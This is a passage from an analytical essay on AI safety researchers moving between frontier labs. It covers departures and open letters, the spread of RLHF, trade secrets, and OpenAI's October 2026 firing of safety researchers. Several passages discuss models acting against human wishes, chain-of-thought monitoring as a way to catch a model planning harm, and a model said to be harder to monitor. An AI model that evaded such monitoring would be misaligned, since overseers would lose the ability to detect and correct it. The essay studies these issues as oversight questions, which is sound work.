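| All five must work: chance of staying safe | 59%, rising to 66% | 3%, rising to 6% |
| Any one is enough: chance of disaster | 0.001%, falling to zero | 3%, falling to zero |

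The hire does more good at the careful lab if every part has to work, because the other four parts are unlikely to fail there. If the parts overlap, the hire should go to the careless lab, since the careful one has almost no risk left to remove. The commenter added that anyone who believes in the O-ring picture should be less keen to work at any frontier lab.

Real labs probably have both safeguards that overlap and O-ring steps, where one failure defeats the rest. Technical safeguards overlap, since monitoring may catch a dangerous ability that testing missed. The decision to launch is more like an O-ring, because good test results are useless if managers ignore them. A safety researcher at a careless lab can therefore expect to achieve the most by working on safeguards that don't depend on a manager's agreement.

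In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research imagined a company whose leaders don't take seriously the risk of models acting against human wishes, but which employs ten people who do. The ten have little political capital, so their safeguards must use few resources and not make anyone else's job harder. Shlegeris still thought they could substantially reduce the company's risk, and that ten was "much better than zero". He usually advises people not to leave a lab that has very few safety staff. He thinks one more person makes much less difference at Anthropic, which already has many people who would try to put safeguards in place.

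Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that almost every useful safeguard disturbs someone else's work. He named one likely exception, which was to review records of how staff had used the company's own models. Shlegeris had imagined the ten getting 3% of the company's computing power, but Shah thought 0.3% was more realistic. Another commenter pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had even promised its superalignment team. Shah thought ten well-chosen people might achieve something but ten typical safety researchers probably wouldn't. One of the scenario's defenders agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

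xAI, with two or three safety staff by press accounts, doesn't have ten people of either kind. Shlegeris's argument suggests that the next few hires there could be unusually valuable, and Shah's that they would need to be good at office politics.

### Joining with reservations

Joe Carlsmith knew most of these objections when he joined Anthropic. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and had written at length about how AI might escape human control. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he would help design the document that describes how Claude should behave.

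He accepted that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent, which could lead to groupthink, discourage people from criticising the company and leave the field exposed if it failed. But he thought he could do this job better at Anthropic than elsewhere, so he was "mostly just biting the bullet". His reasoning makes sense for one person, but it also shows how talent becomes concentrated, since each recruit can have a good reason to join and adds little to the total.

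Some critics think Anthropic does more harm than good by intensifying the race. Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably helped on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He noted that a fair comparison would also have to account for what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. In any case, he thought a person could do good work inside a harmful company, and he believed some people he knew were doing so.

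Others argue that the priority is to slow AI development, and that this is easier to work on from outside the labs. Carlsmith also wants a slowdown, but he thinks someone has to use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. He thinks a lab can help bring about a slowdown by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation, but he is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing this at a crippling cost to its business.

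Before he joined Anthropic, he and the company agreed that it would have to approve anything he wrote about his work there, but that he could write about other subjects, including AI, without approval. If this didn't work in practice, he would see it as a strong reason to leave. A junior evaluator probably can't negotiate the terms that a well-known writer can.

Carlsmith didn't want anyone to take his move to Anthropic as an endorsement. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more, and said that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. Researchers who resign from AI labs express similar concerns.

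### Leaving altogether

Jacob Coxon worked on making models more capable through pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast quantities of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later, according to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a digest of interviews with former lab staff. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had considered Anthropic more cautious than OpenAI. He is one of the few people who have worked at both labs and compared them publicly.

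Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He concluded that neither company was acting responsibly and left the industry. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, but not fake.

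If he is right, two labs can be in the same race even if one lab's staff understand the danger better. His evidence is limited because someone who spends four months in pretraining may see little of how a lab tests its models or decides to launch them. His career also supports an older complaint, made in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic people who then make models more capable. Anthropic's reputation for caution seems to have helped attract Coxon.

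His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who was staying at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. In Hirschman's terms, the resignation was an exit that gave Hubinger an occasion for voice. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of attention to AI risk, although lab chief executives' calls for a slowdown also contributed to it.

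Public resignations may draw attention without leading governments to act. *Safety Conscious Researchers should leave Anthropic* (Deogin, 2025), an April Fools' joke, professed confidence that governments would step in once researchers quit publicly, and gave a risk above 10%. It then proposed that the researchers start a new, safer lab, as Anthropic's founders had done.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton thinks that competition makes every lab underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an accident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck.

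Benton would count it as a win if AI progress merely stayed at its current pace. He believes people could build the technical means to hold it there, but that the political will is missing and won't appear until outsiders can see what the labs are doing. Companies that agreed with each other to show restraint would also risk breaking competition law. He wants AI companies to report accidents and near misses, and to let independent assessors check whether they meet minimum standards.

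He avoids choosing between labs by moving to METR, which works with several. Anthropic loses a safety researcher, but not to a competitor. However, METR can't stop a launch and depends on the labs for access.

### Bengio's appeal and the answers to it

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He admits that he long played down the risks of AI because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he suspects that people at the labs are making the same mistake. He thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the labs' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals would behave worse.

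Bengio invites them to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. He concedes that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public.

Nobody at a frontier lab seems to have published a reply to Bengio, but others had already responded to the general argument for leaving. An earlier forum exchange, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, includes the view that even a largely ceremonial safety job lets someone see what is going on at a top lab. Staff may also have more power than Bengio suggests. Days before his letter, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers were reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic from within.

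The total-risk model gives a rough idea of what his proposal would have to achieve. Suppose each of the three invented labs loses a safety researcher and becomes a tenth riskier. Total risk then rises from 16.2% to 17.7%. To offset this, the researchers' work outside the labs would have to cut the risk at every lab by about 9%. Regulation might do that, and so might a safer AI design, but only if the labs adopted it.

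It would also matter who left, because the people most likely to listen to Bengio are the kind of critics Hirschman worried organizations would lose. Staff can also stay and speak out. *Safety researchers should take public stance* urges safety researchers at the labs to say openly that nobody should be building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A commenter objected that this assumes a ban is the best plan. Hubinger's statement shows that a senior researcher can at least say something alarming in public and keep his job.

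### Distrust between labs

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led a research infrastructure team before leaving in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh argues that good intentions can make a lab less careful. If Anthropic's staff believe their company will do more good than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which they can use to justify one compromise on safety after another.

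The same belief gives them a motive to think badly of competitors, especially OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The more charitably they see OpenAI, the harder it is to justify racing against it. Zarkesh worries that this distrust will prevent an agreement to slow down together, because one would involve judgement calls even with outside evaluators. The letter praises OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which labs usually guard closely, without any promise that rivals would do the same. But it also says that OpenAI may favour a limit based on those figures out of self-interest, and that they are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

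Zarkesh has shown that Anthropic has a motive to be pessimistic. That is a reason to check its pessimism against evidence, but the pessimism could still be correct, and events at OpenAI that summer gave its rivals good reasons for concern.

In the race models, labs take more risks when they dislike the idea of a rival winning. Staff moves could strengthen that dislike. People who leave a lab because they distrust its leaders take the distrust with them, and Anthropic's founders and several of its leading safety researchers came from OpenAI. Their warnings may be well founded, but their new colleagues hear mostly from people who were unhappy enough to leave. Someone who changes labs for ordinary reasons, or who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI as Dylan Scandinaro did, might give a more balanced picture. Zarkesh came to see OpenAI differently after leaving Anthropic and talking to hundreds of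 people, including employees of other labs.

### Whose views get published

Almost everyone quoted here had just changed jobs or was recruiting. Carlsmith wrote between two jobs, Coxon posted on the day he resigned, and Bengio wants staff for LawZero. People who have made a hard decision have a motive to believe it was right. The quotes also mostly leave out people who had no occasion to write an open letter, such as someone who has worked contentedly on evaluations at Google DeepMind for years.

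Most people who leave AI labs don't write a resignation letter. Shlegeris had talked to many people who left labs they thought weren't cautious enough, and most hadn't directly criticised their old employers. They had left mainly because they found the work unpleasant or thought they could do better research elsewhere. Resignation letters therefore probably make departures look more like protests than they usually are. Zarkesh adds that few people leave Anthropic, so few can describe how it looks from outside.

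Money affects who speaks out. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's value. Giving up the shares makes his sincerity easier to believe. A colleague with several years' worth of shares would have more to lose by damaging the company. According to Huxiu, labs may also make departing staff promise not to criticise them to keep shares they have already earned, though Carlsmith notes that Anthropic has stopped using its secret agreements of this kind.

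In the comments on Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee said that their shares hardly affected their decisions, and that the people around them distorted their judgement far more. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Zarkesh, who was surrounded by intelligent people with similar biases, didn't fully notice the motivated reasoning until after leaving, which suggests that both commenters had a point.

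The pressure may extend to people who have never worked at a lab. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) argues that the AI safety field puts too much effort into winning the labs' trust and too little into holding them to account publicly. Junior researchers hesitate to criticise companies they may want to join, and some reportedly apply to safety fellowships mainly as a quick way into a lab. Douglas cites Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as an example because its chief executive and Carlsmith both left for Anthropic. If Douglas is right, the public debate understates how many people have doubts about the labs.

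### The facts in dispute

Carlsmith, Coxon, Benton and Bengio all think that the danger is severe and that no lab is ready for it. They disagree mostly about what one person's choice of job will change.

Safety researchers disagree about whether staff can get a lab to make sacrifices. According to Huxiu, former employees describe leaders who listen earnestly and promise to change, but don't. Zarkesh, though a critic, credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. The people who stayed may have influenced those decisions, but the decisions also followed a summer of accidents and public resignations. Meeting minutes would help settle this, but the labs don't publish any.

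Safety researchers also make different assumptions about who replaces a person who leaves. The staff Benton describes fear that someone less conscientious will take over their work. If they are right, leaving does harm even when the lab fills the job quickly. A lab could reduce the uncertainty about who takes over by reporting how long safety posts stay empty and how experienced the replacements are.

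Zarkesh believes Anthropic has pushed OpenAI and Google to race harder. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured either. Anthropic's overall effect depends partly on how much safety researchers themselves speed up the race. Carlsmith thinks parts of the safety community have exaggerated that danger.

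## Capability knowledge and trade secrets that travel with safety staff

People who think safety researchers sped up the AI race usually point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others published an early version in 2017. They trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using human feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. Five years later OpenAI used RLHF to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

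### Why the two kinds of knowledge are entangled

Safety work is hard to separate from capability work, because alignment methods make models do what people want, which customers pay for, and because researchers need strong models to practise on. Amodei wanted to try RLHF on a language model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values, according to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. No such model existed, so Amodei and other safety researchers helped to train larger ones, which became GPT-2 and GPT-3. During this work, Amodei's team worked out the scaling laws that later guided Anthropic.

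Hao also describes a safety researcher taking capability knowledge to a rival. Geoffrey Irving, a research lead in OpenAI's safety group, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI. It argued for building larger language models and for the idea that language might be enough to reach general AI. But DeepMind put more resources into larger language models only after OpenAI launched GPT-3 the following year. The memo may have prepared people at DeepMind to take GPT-3 seriously, but GPT-3 itself seems to have been the main reason DeepMind added resources.

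Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI rely on human judgement, so it was worth learning how to train models with it. He didn't think all progress on RLHF counted as progress on alignment. He also thought RLHF did little for companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well.

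One critic replied that this was a strange thing to believe just after ChatGPT's success, when RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. This gives RLHF too much credit, since ChatGPT also had a better underlying model than the original GPT-3 and a free website that anyone could use. But the critic was right about the arms race. Google's leaders panicked and merged their two main AI labs to catch up.

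A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT, would probably have found RLHF or something equally good without help from alignment researchers. If so, those researchers sped up the AI race less than the critics think, but they also deserve less credit for making chatbots better behaved.

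The critics have a stronger case about scaling. Before ChatGPT, leaders at Google and Meta had been reluctant to spend heavily on a giant language model. Amodei argued for training GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. He expected other companies to build such models soon anyway, and wanted OpenAI to have time to make them safe first. Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman also backed the plan, but it is hard to argue that the safety researchers played no part in it.

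Every frontier lab now knows how to do RLHF, so a new hire who understands it adds little. Knowledge of methods still in development is more valuable. If a researcher finds a reliable way to supervise tasks that people can't check, a lab can use it to train models on those tasks and sell the resulting models. Anthropic's experiment in training an assistant without human labels is already close to this.

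### What each practice gives away

Some safety jobs require much more knowledge than others of how a lab builds its models. Nobody has measured the difference, but the table ranks the jobs roughly, from least exposure at the top to most at the bottom.

| Practice | What someone who knows it could give away |
|---|---|
| Release reviews and divided authority | Who has to approve a launch, and almost nothing about the model |
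| Incident reporting | What went wrong, and occasionally how the lab trained the model |
| Red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Ways around a model's safeguards |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Ways to get more out of a model, and which abilities are within reach |
| Security | Where a lab keeps its models and how it protects them |
| Alignment training | Methods, data and settings that also improve the product |

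Under divided authority, no single person can alter, release or copy a model. Knowing how a lab arranges this would not help a rival build a better model.

Incident reports are usually safe to share too. US airlines pool safety data with the Federal Aviation Administration and one another to learn from each other's mistakes. An AI lab could similarly warn its rivals about an accident like the attack on Hugging Face without saying how it had trained the models. This is harder when the training caused the accident. Labs also have reasons to keep quiet that are unrelated to capability, such as fear of being sued.

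Evaluations expose more capability knowledge, because the methods that bring out a model's abilities can also improve the product. Tools that help a model find security flaws in a test may also help it do so for a paying customer. If a lab learns from evaluation results that a rival's model can do something useful, it knows the capability is possible and may decide to build it.

Knowing how a lab guards its models doesn't help anyone train a better one, but it could help a thief steal a model, along with what the lab had learned. Computer security specialists face a similar problem, and they publish general advice but share the details privately or in closed groups. Labs could do the same with the more sensitive parts of evaluation.

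Job titles are a poor guide to what someone knows. A person who runs release reviews may sit beside the engineers who train the models and hear about their work every day. The OpenAI reorganisation that gave safety staff an earlier role in decisions about models probably also gave them more knowledge that a rival would want.

### What AI hires do for sales

The best available measurement covers AI staff in general. For *AI Spillover is Different*, the researchers searched 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related keywords and found about 1.2 million people who worked on AI. They then looked at 3,502 companies listed on the stock market. For each one, they worked out where its AI hires of the previous five years had come from, and how much of the workforce at those places worked on AI:

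AI pool = sum over all source firms of (AI share of the firm's workforce × share of the AI hires who came from it)

If half of a company's AI hires came from a firm where 10% of staff worked on AI and half from one where 2% did, its pool would be 6%. The researchers tested whether companies with larger pools sold more than expected given their materials, capital and own staff.

They did, but only slightly. The main estimate is about 0.5%, meaning that doubling the pool is associated with roughly a third of a percent more sales. Earlier studies estimated 2% to 3% for ordinary IT staff. But IT staff made up about 2% of the workforce and AI staff only 0.2%, so the researchers calculate that AI staff transfer two to three times as much relative to their numbers.

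Successful companies might find it easier to hire from firms with a lot of AI staff, so the researchers checked whether this explained the result. They used differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete agreements, which forbid people to join a competitor for a time after they leave. These differences affect who can move but shouldn't otherwise affect a hiring company's sales. The effect was still positive and was larger than before, but the researchers cautiously relied only on its direction.

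Companies gained most by hiring from firms with few layers of management or a habit of running many experiments. Once the researchers accounted for either of these, the share of the old firm's workforce that worked on AI no longer made a significant difference. People from such firms tended to have broader jobs and got larger pay rises when they moved. This suggests that a safety researcher who has worked closely with the engineers who train a lab's models will bring more capability knowledge than one from a separate team.

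However, the measure of flatness may be misleading. It divides a firm's headcount by its number of job levels, which can't exceed 12. A company with 100,000 employees will therefore score as much flatter than a start-up with 50, even if the company is very bureaucratic. Part of the result may reflect the size of the firm that people left rather than its flatness.

The study can't isolate safety staff. Its keywords pick out anyone who works on AI, including people who build shopping recommendations, and many safety researchers have titles like "member of technical staff". OpenAI and Anthropic weren't publicly listed in those years, so they could appear only as places people left. The study also measures sales, so a safety hire who successfully persuaded a company to delay a risky product would show up as a loss. In the total-risk model's example, a 3% rise in risk was enough to cancel out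 the benefit of a hire whose advice the lab mostly ignored. The study doesn't show whether a typical safety hire brings enough capability knowledge to raise risk by that much.

Differences in pay suggest that labs probably don't see safety staff as the main way to get a rival's capability knowledge. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million, while OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. The two aren't directly comparable, because a package can cover several years and include a lot of shares, but the gap is very large. Labs can and do hire the people who built a rival's models. Safety hires bring more capability knowledge with them, but a lot would move between labs anyway.

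### What a mover may legally take

A trade secret is information that its owner tries to keep confidential and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Safety knowledge can be a trade secret too. If a lab found a way to monitor its models at half the usual cost, it would have an advantage over its rivals and a commercial reason to hide the method, even though the world would be safer if every lab used it.

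Trade-secret law generally lets people use their skills and experience in a new job but forbids them to take particular secrets. An evaluator might therefore be free to use their sense of when a low score looks suspicious, but not the list of prompts that raised the score. Many cases fall in between, such as remembering that a certain type of prompt never worked. California, where most of the American labs are based, bans non-compete agreements, so a lab there can't use one to stop a safety researcher from joining a rival and has to rely on confidentiality to limit what the researcher brings.

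Kroll and colleagues note that one might expect contracts and intellectual property rules to tie safety-minded staff to their employers' commercial interests. They cite Keller and Aplin's argument that democratic governance should help decide how far these protections extend in American and European law, which would leave room for targeted disclosures about how AI systems behave. Kroll and colleagues compare this to aviation and medicine, where protected reporting schemes make it safer for staff to report hazards. The argument is about what the law should allow, and a researcher can't count on a court to agree. Such disclosures would also mostly help outsiders find out that a model behaves badly, and a rival that wanted to copy the fix would still need to learn the method.

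Confidentiality agreements can cover more than trade secrets. Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) reproduces part of a letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about such broad agreements. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and how well their protections work, but have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. They said employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that the agreements made this harder.

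### The October 2026 firings

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni shows how unclear the limits can be, even for people whose jobs involve talking to outsiders. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research. By the time they joined, they had also started a paper on chain-of-thought monitoring with researchers from across the industry. People can sometimes catch a model planning something harmful by reading its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

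Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating the attack on Hugging Face at the company's request. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments not to build models that nobody could monitor. On 1 September The Information reported concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman, citing reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' misbehaviour and made Astra less auditable. Three days later Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The firings became public on 1 October.

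The three safety researchers OpenAI fired had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI later said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026) that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and didn't link the firings to METR or Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It also said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute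 over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. He also said publicly that OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, checked with his managers, and understood that senior people supported the work. All three deny leaking the Astra story, which they say undermined their own efforts.

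Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department didn't remove her access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. If her account is accurate and complete, her dismissal had little to do with sharing safety information outside the lab.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The researchers say they stayed within their jobs and the norms of the time, but they don't deny sharing sensitive information. OpenAI says they broke clear policies. People can follow the custom of their workplace and still break a written rule, especially if managers have started to enforce it more strictly. The policies and the messages would probably settle this, but neither side has published them.

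Woo and Palazzolo reported in 2024 that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The reporters couldn't establish what either man was accused of leaking. Izmailov had worked on reasoning and spent time on the safety team, and he was one of the main contributors to the weak-to-strong research that Leike and others continued at Anthropic.

The conflict between safety and secrecy is especially hard to avoid in research on monitoring. A researcher may have to describe how the lab built a model to explain why its reasoning has become harder to read. Labs that want to rule out certain designs together also have to tell each other something about the designs they are considering. Removing sensitive details helps up to a point, but the other labs may need the most sensitive one.

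Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, and urged it to keep Altman's promise to independent evaluators. They also asked the company to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety groups. Without such rules, cautious employees will tell outsiders less than they are allowed to, and more of what they know will stay inside the lab until they leave. The lab will then have much less control over that knowledge, because it can review a report before it goes to METR but can't review what a former employee remembers after joining a rival.

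### What a lab could publish instead

The best-known capability knowledge from safety researchers spread mostly through publications. Christiano and his colleagues published RLHF, and Amodei's team published the scaling laws, so any lab could use both without hiring anyone. Someone who changes labs today can add unpublished knowledge from their old lab, such as its training settings, unreleased designs and failed experiments. This knowledge becomes more valuable to rivals as labs become more secretive.

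Labs could publish a lot of safety knowledge, including release procedures, the rules for stopping a launch, and most incident reports, while revealing little about how to build a model. They could also describe how they judge whether a test result is worrying. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that outside assessors already review how it evaluates and interprets risk, and that their work has shaped release decisions. If OpenAI published more of these reviews, evaluators at xAI or DeepSeek could learn from them without any lab losing a researcher.

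Whether to publish alignment training methods is a harder choice. A published method reaches the least careful labs, which may need it most, but it can also give every lab a better product. An employee who changes labs takes the method to only one lab, which is better if the method mainly increases capability and worse if it mainly makes models safer. For methods that draw dangerous abilities out of a model, sharing within a closed group is probably better than publishing or relying on staff moves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum partly to develop shared safety practices, but careless labs may not be members.

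Some knowledge still needs a person to carry it. Evaluators learn much of their judgement by working with someone who already has it, as the Glasgow physicists did. Dissent is also hard to write down as a procedure. A lab could read that it should appoint someone to argue against each launch, but experiments cited by Kroll and colleagues found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect if the team thinks the objections are just part of the procedure. Someone who has seen an evaluation go wrong at another lab is more likely to believe the objections they raise.

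A lab that wanted a new hire's safety judgement without the capability knowledge could keep them away from model training for about the first six months and have them work on evaluations and release reviews. By the end of that period, much of what they knew about their old lab's models would be out of date. But the new lab has an obvious commercial reason to use that knowledge while it is current.
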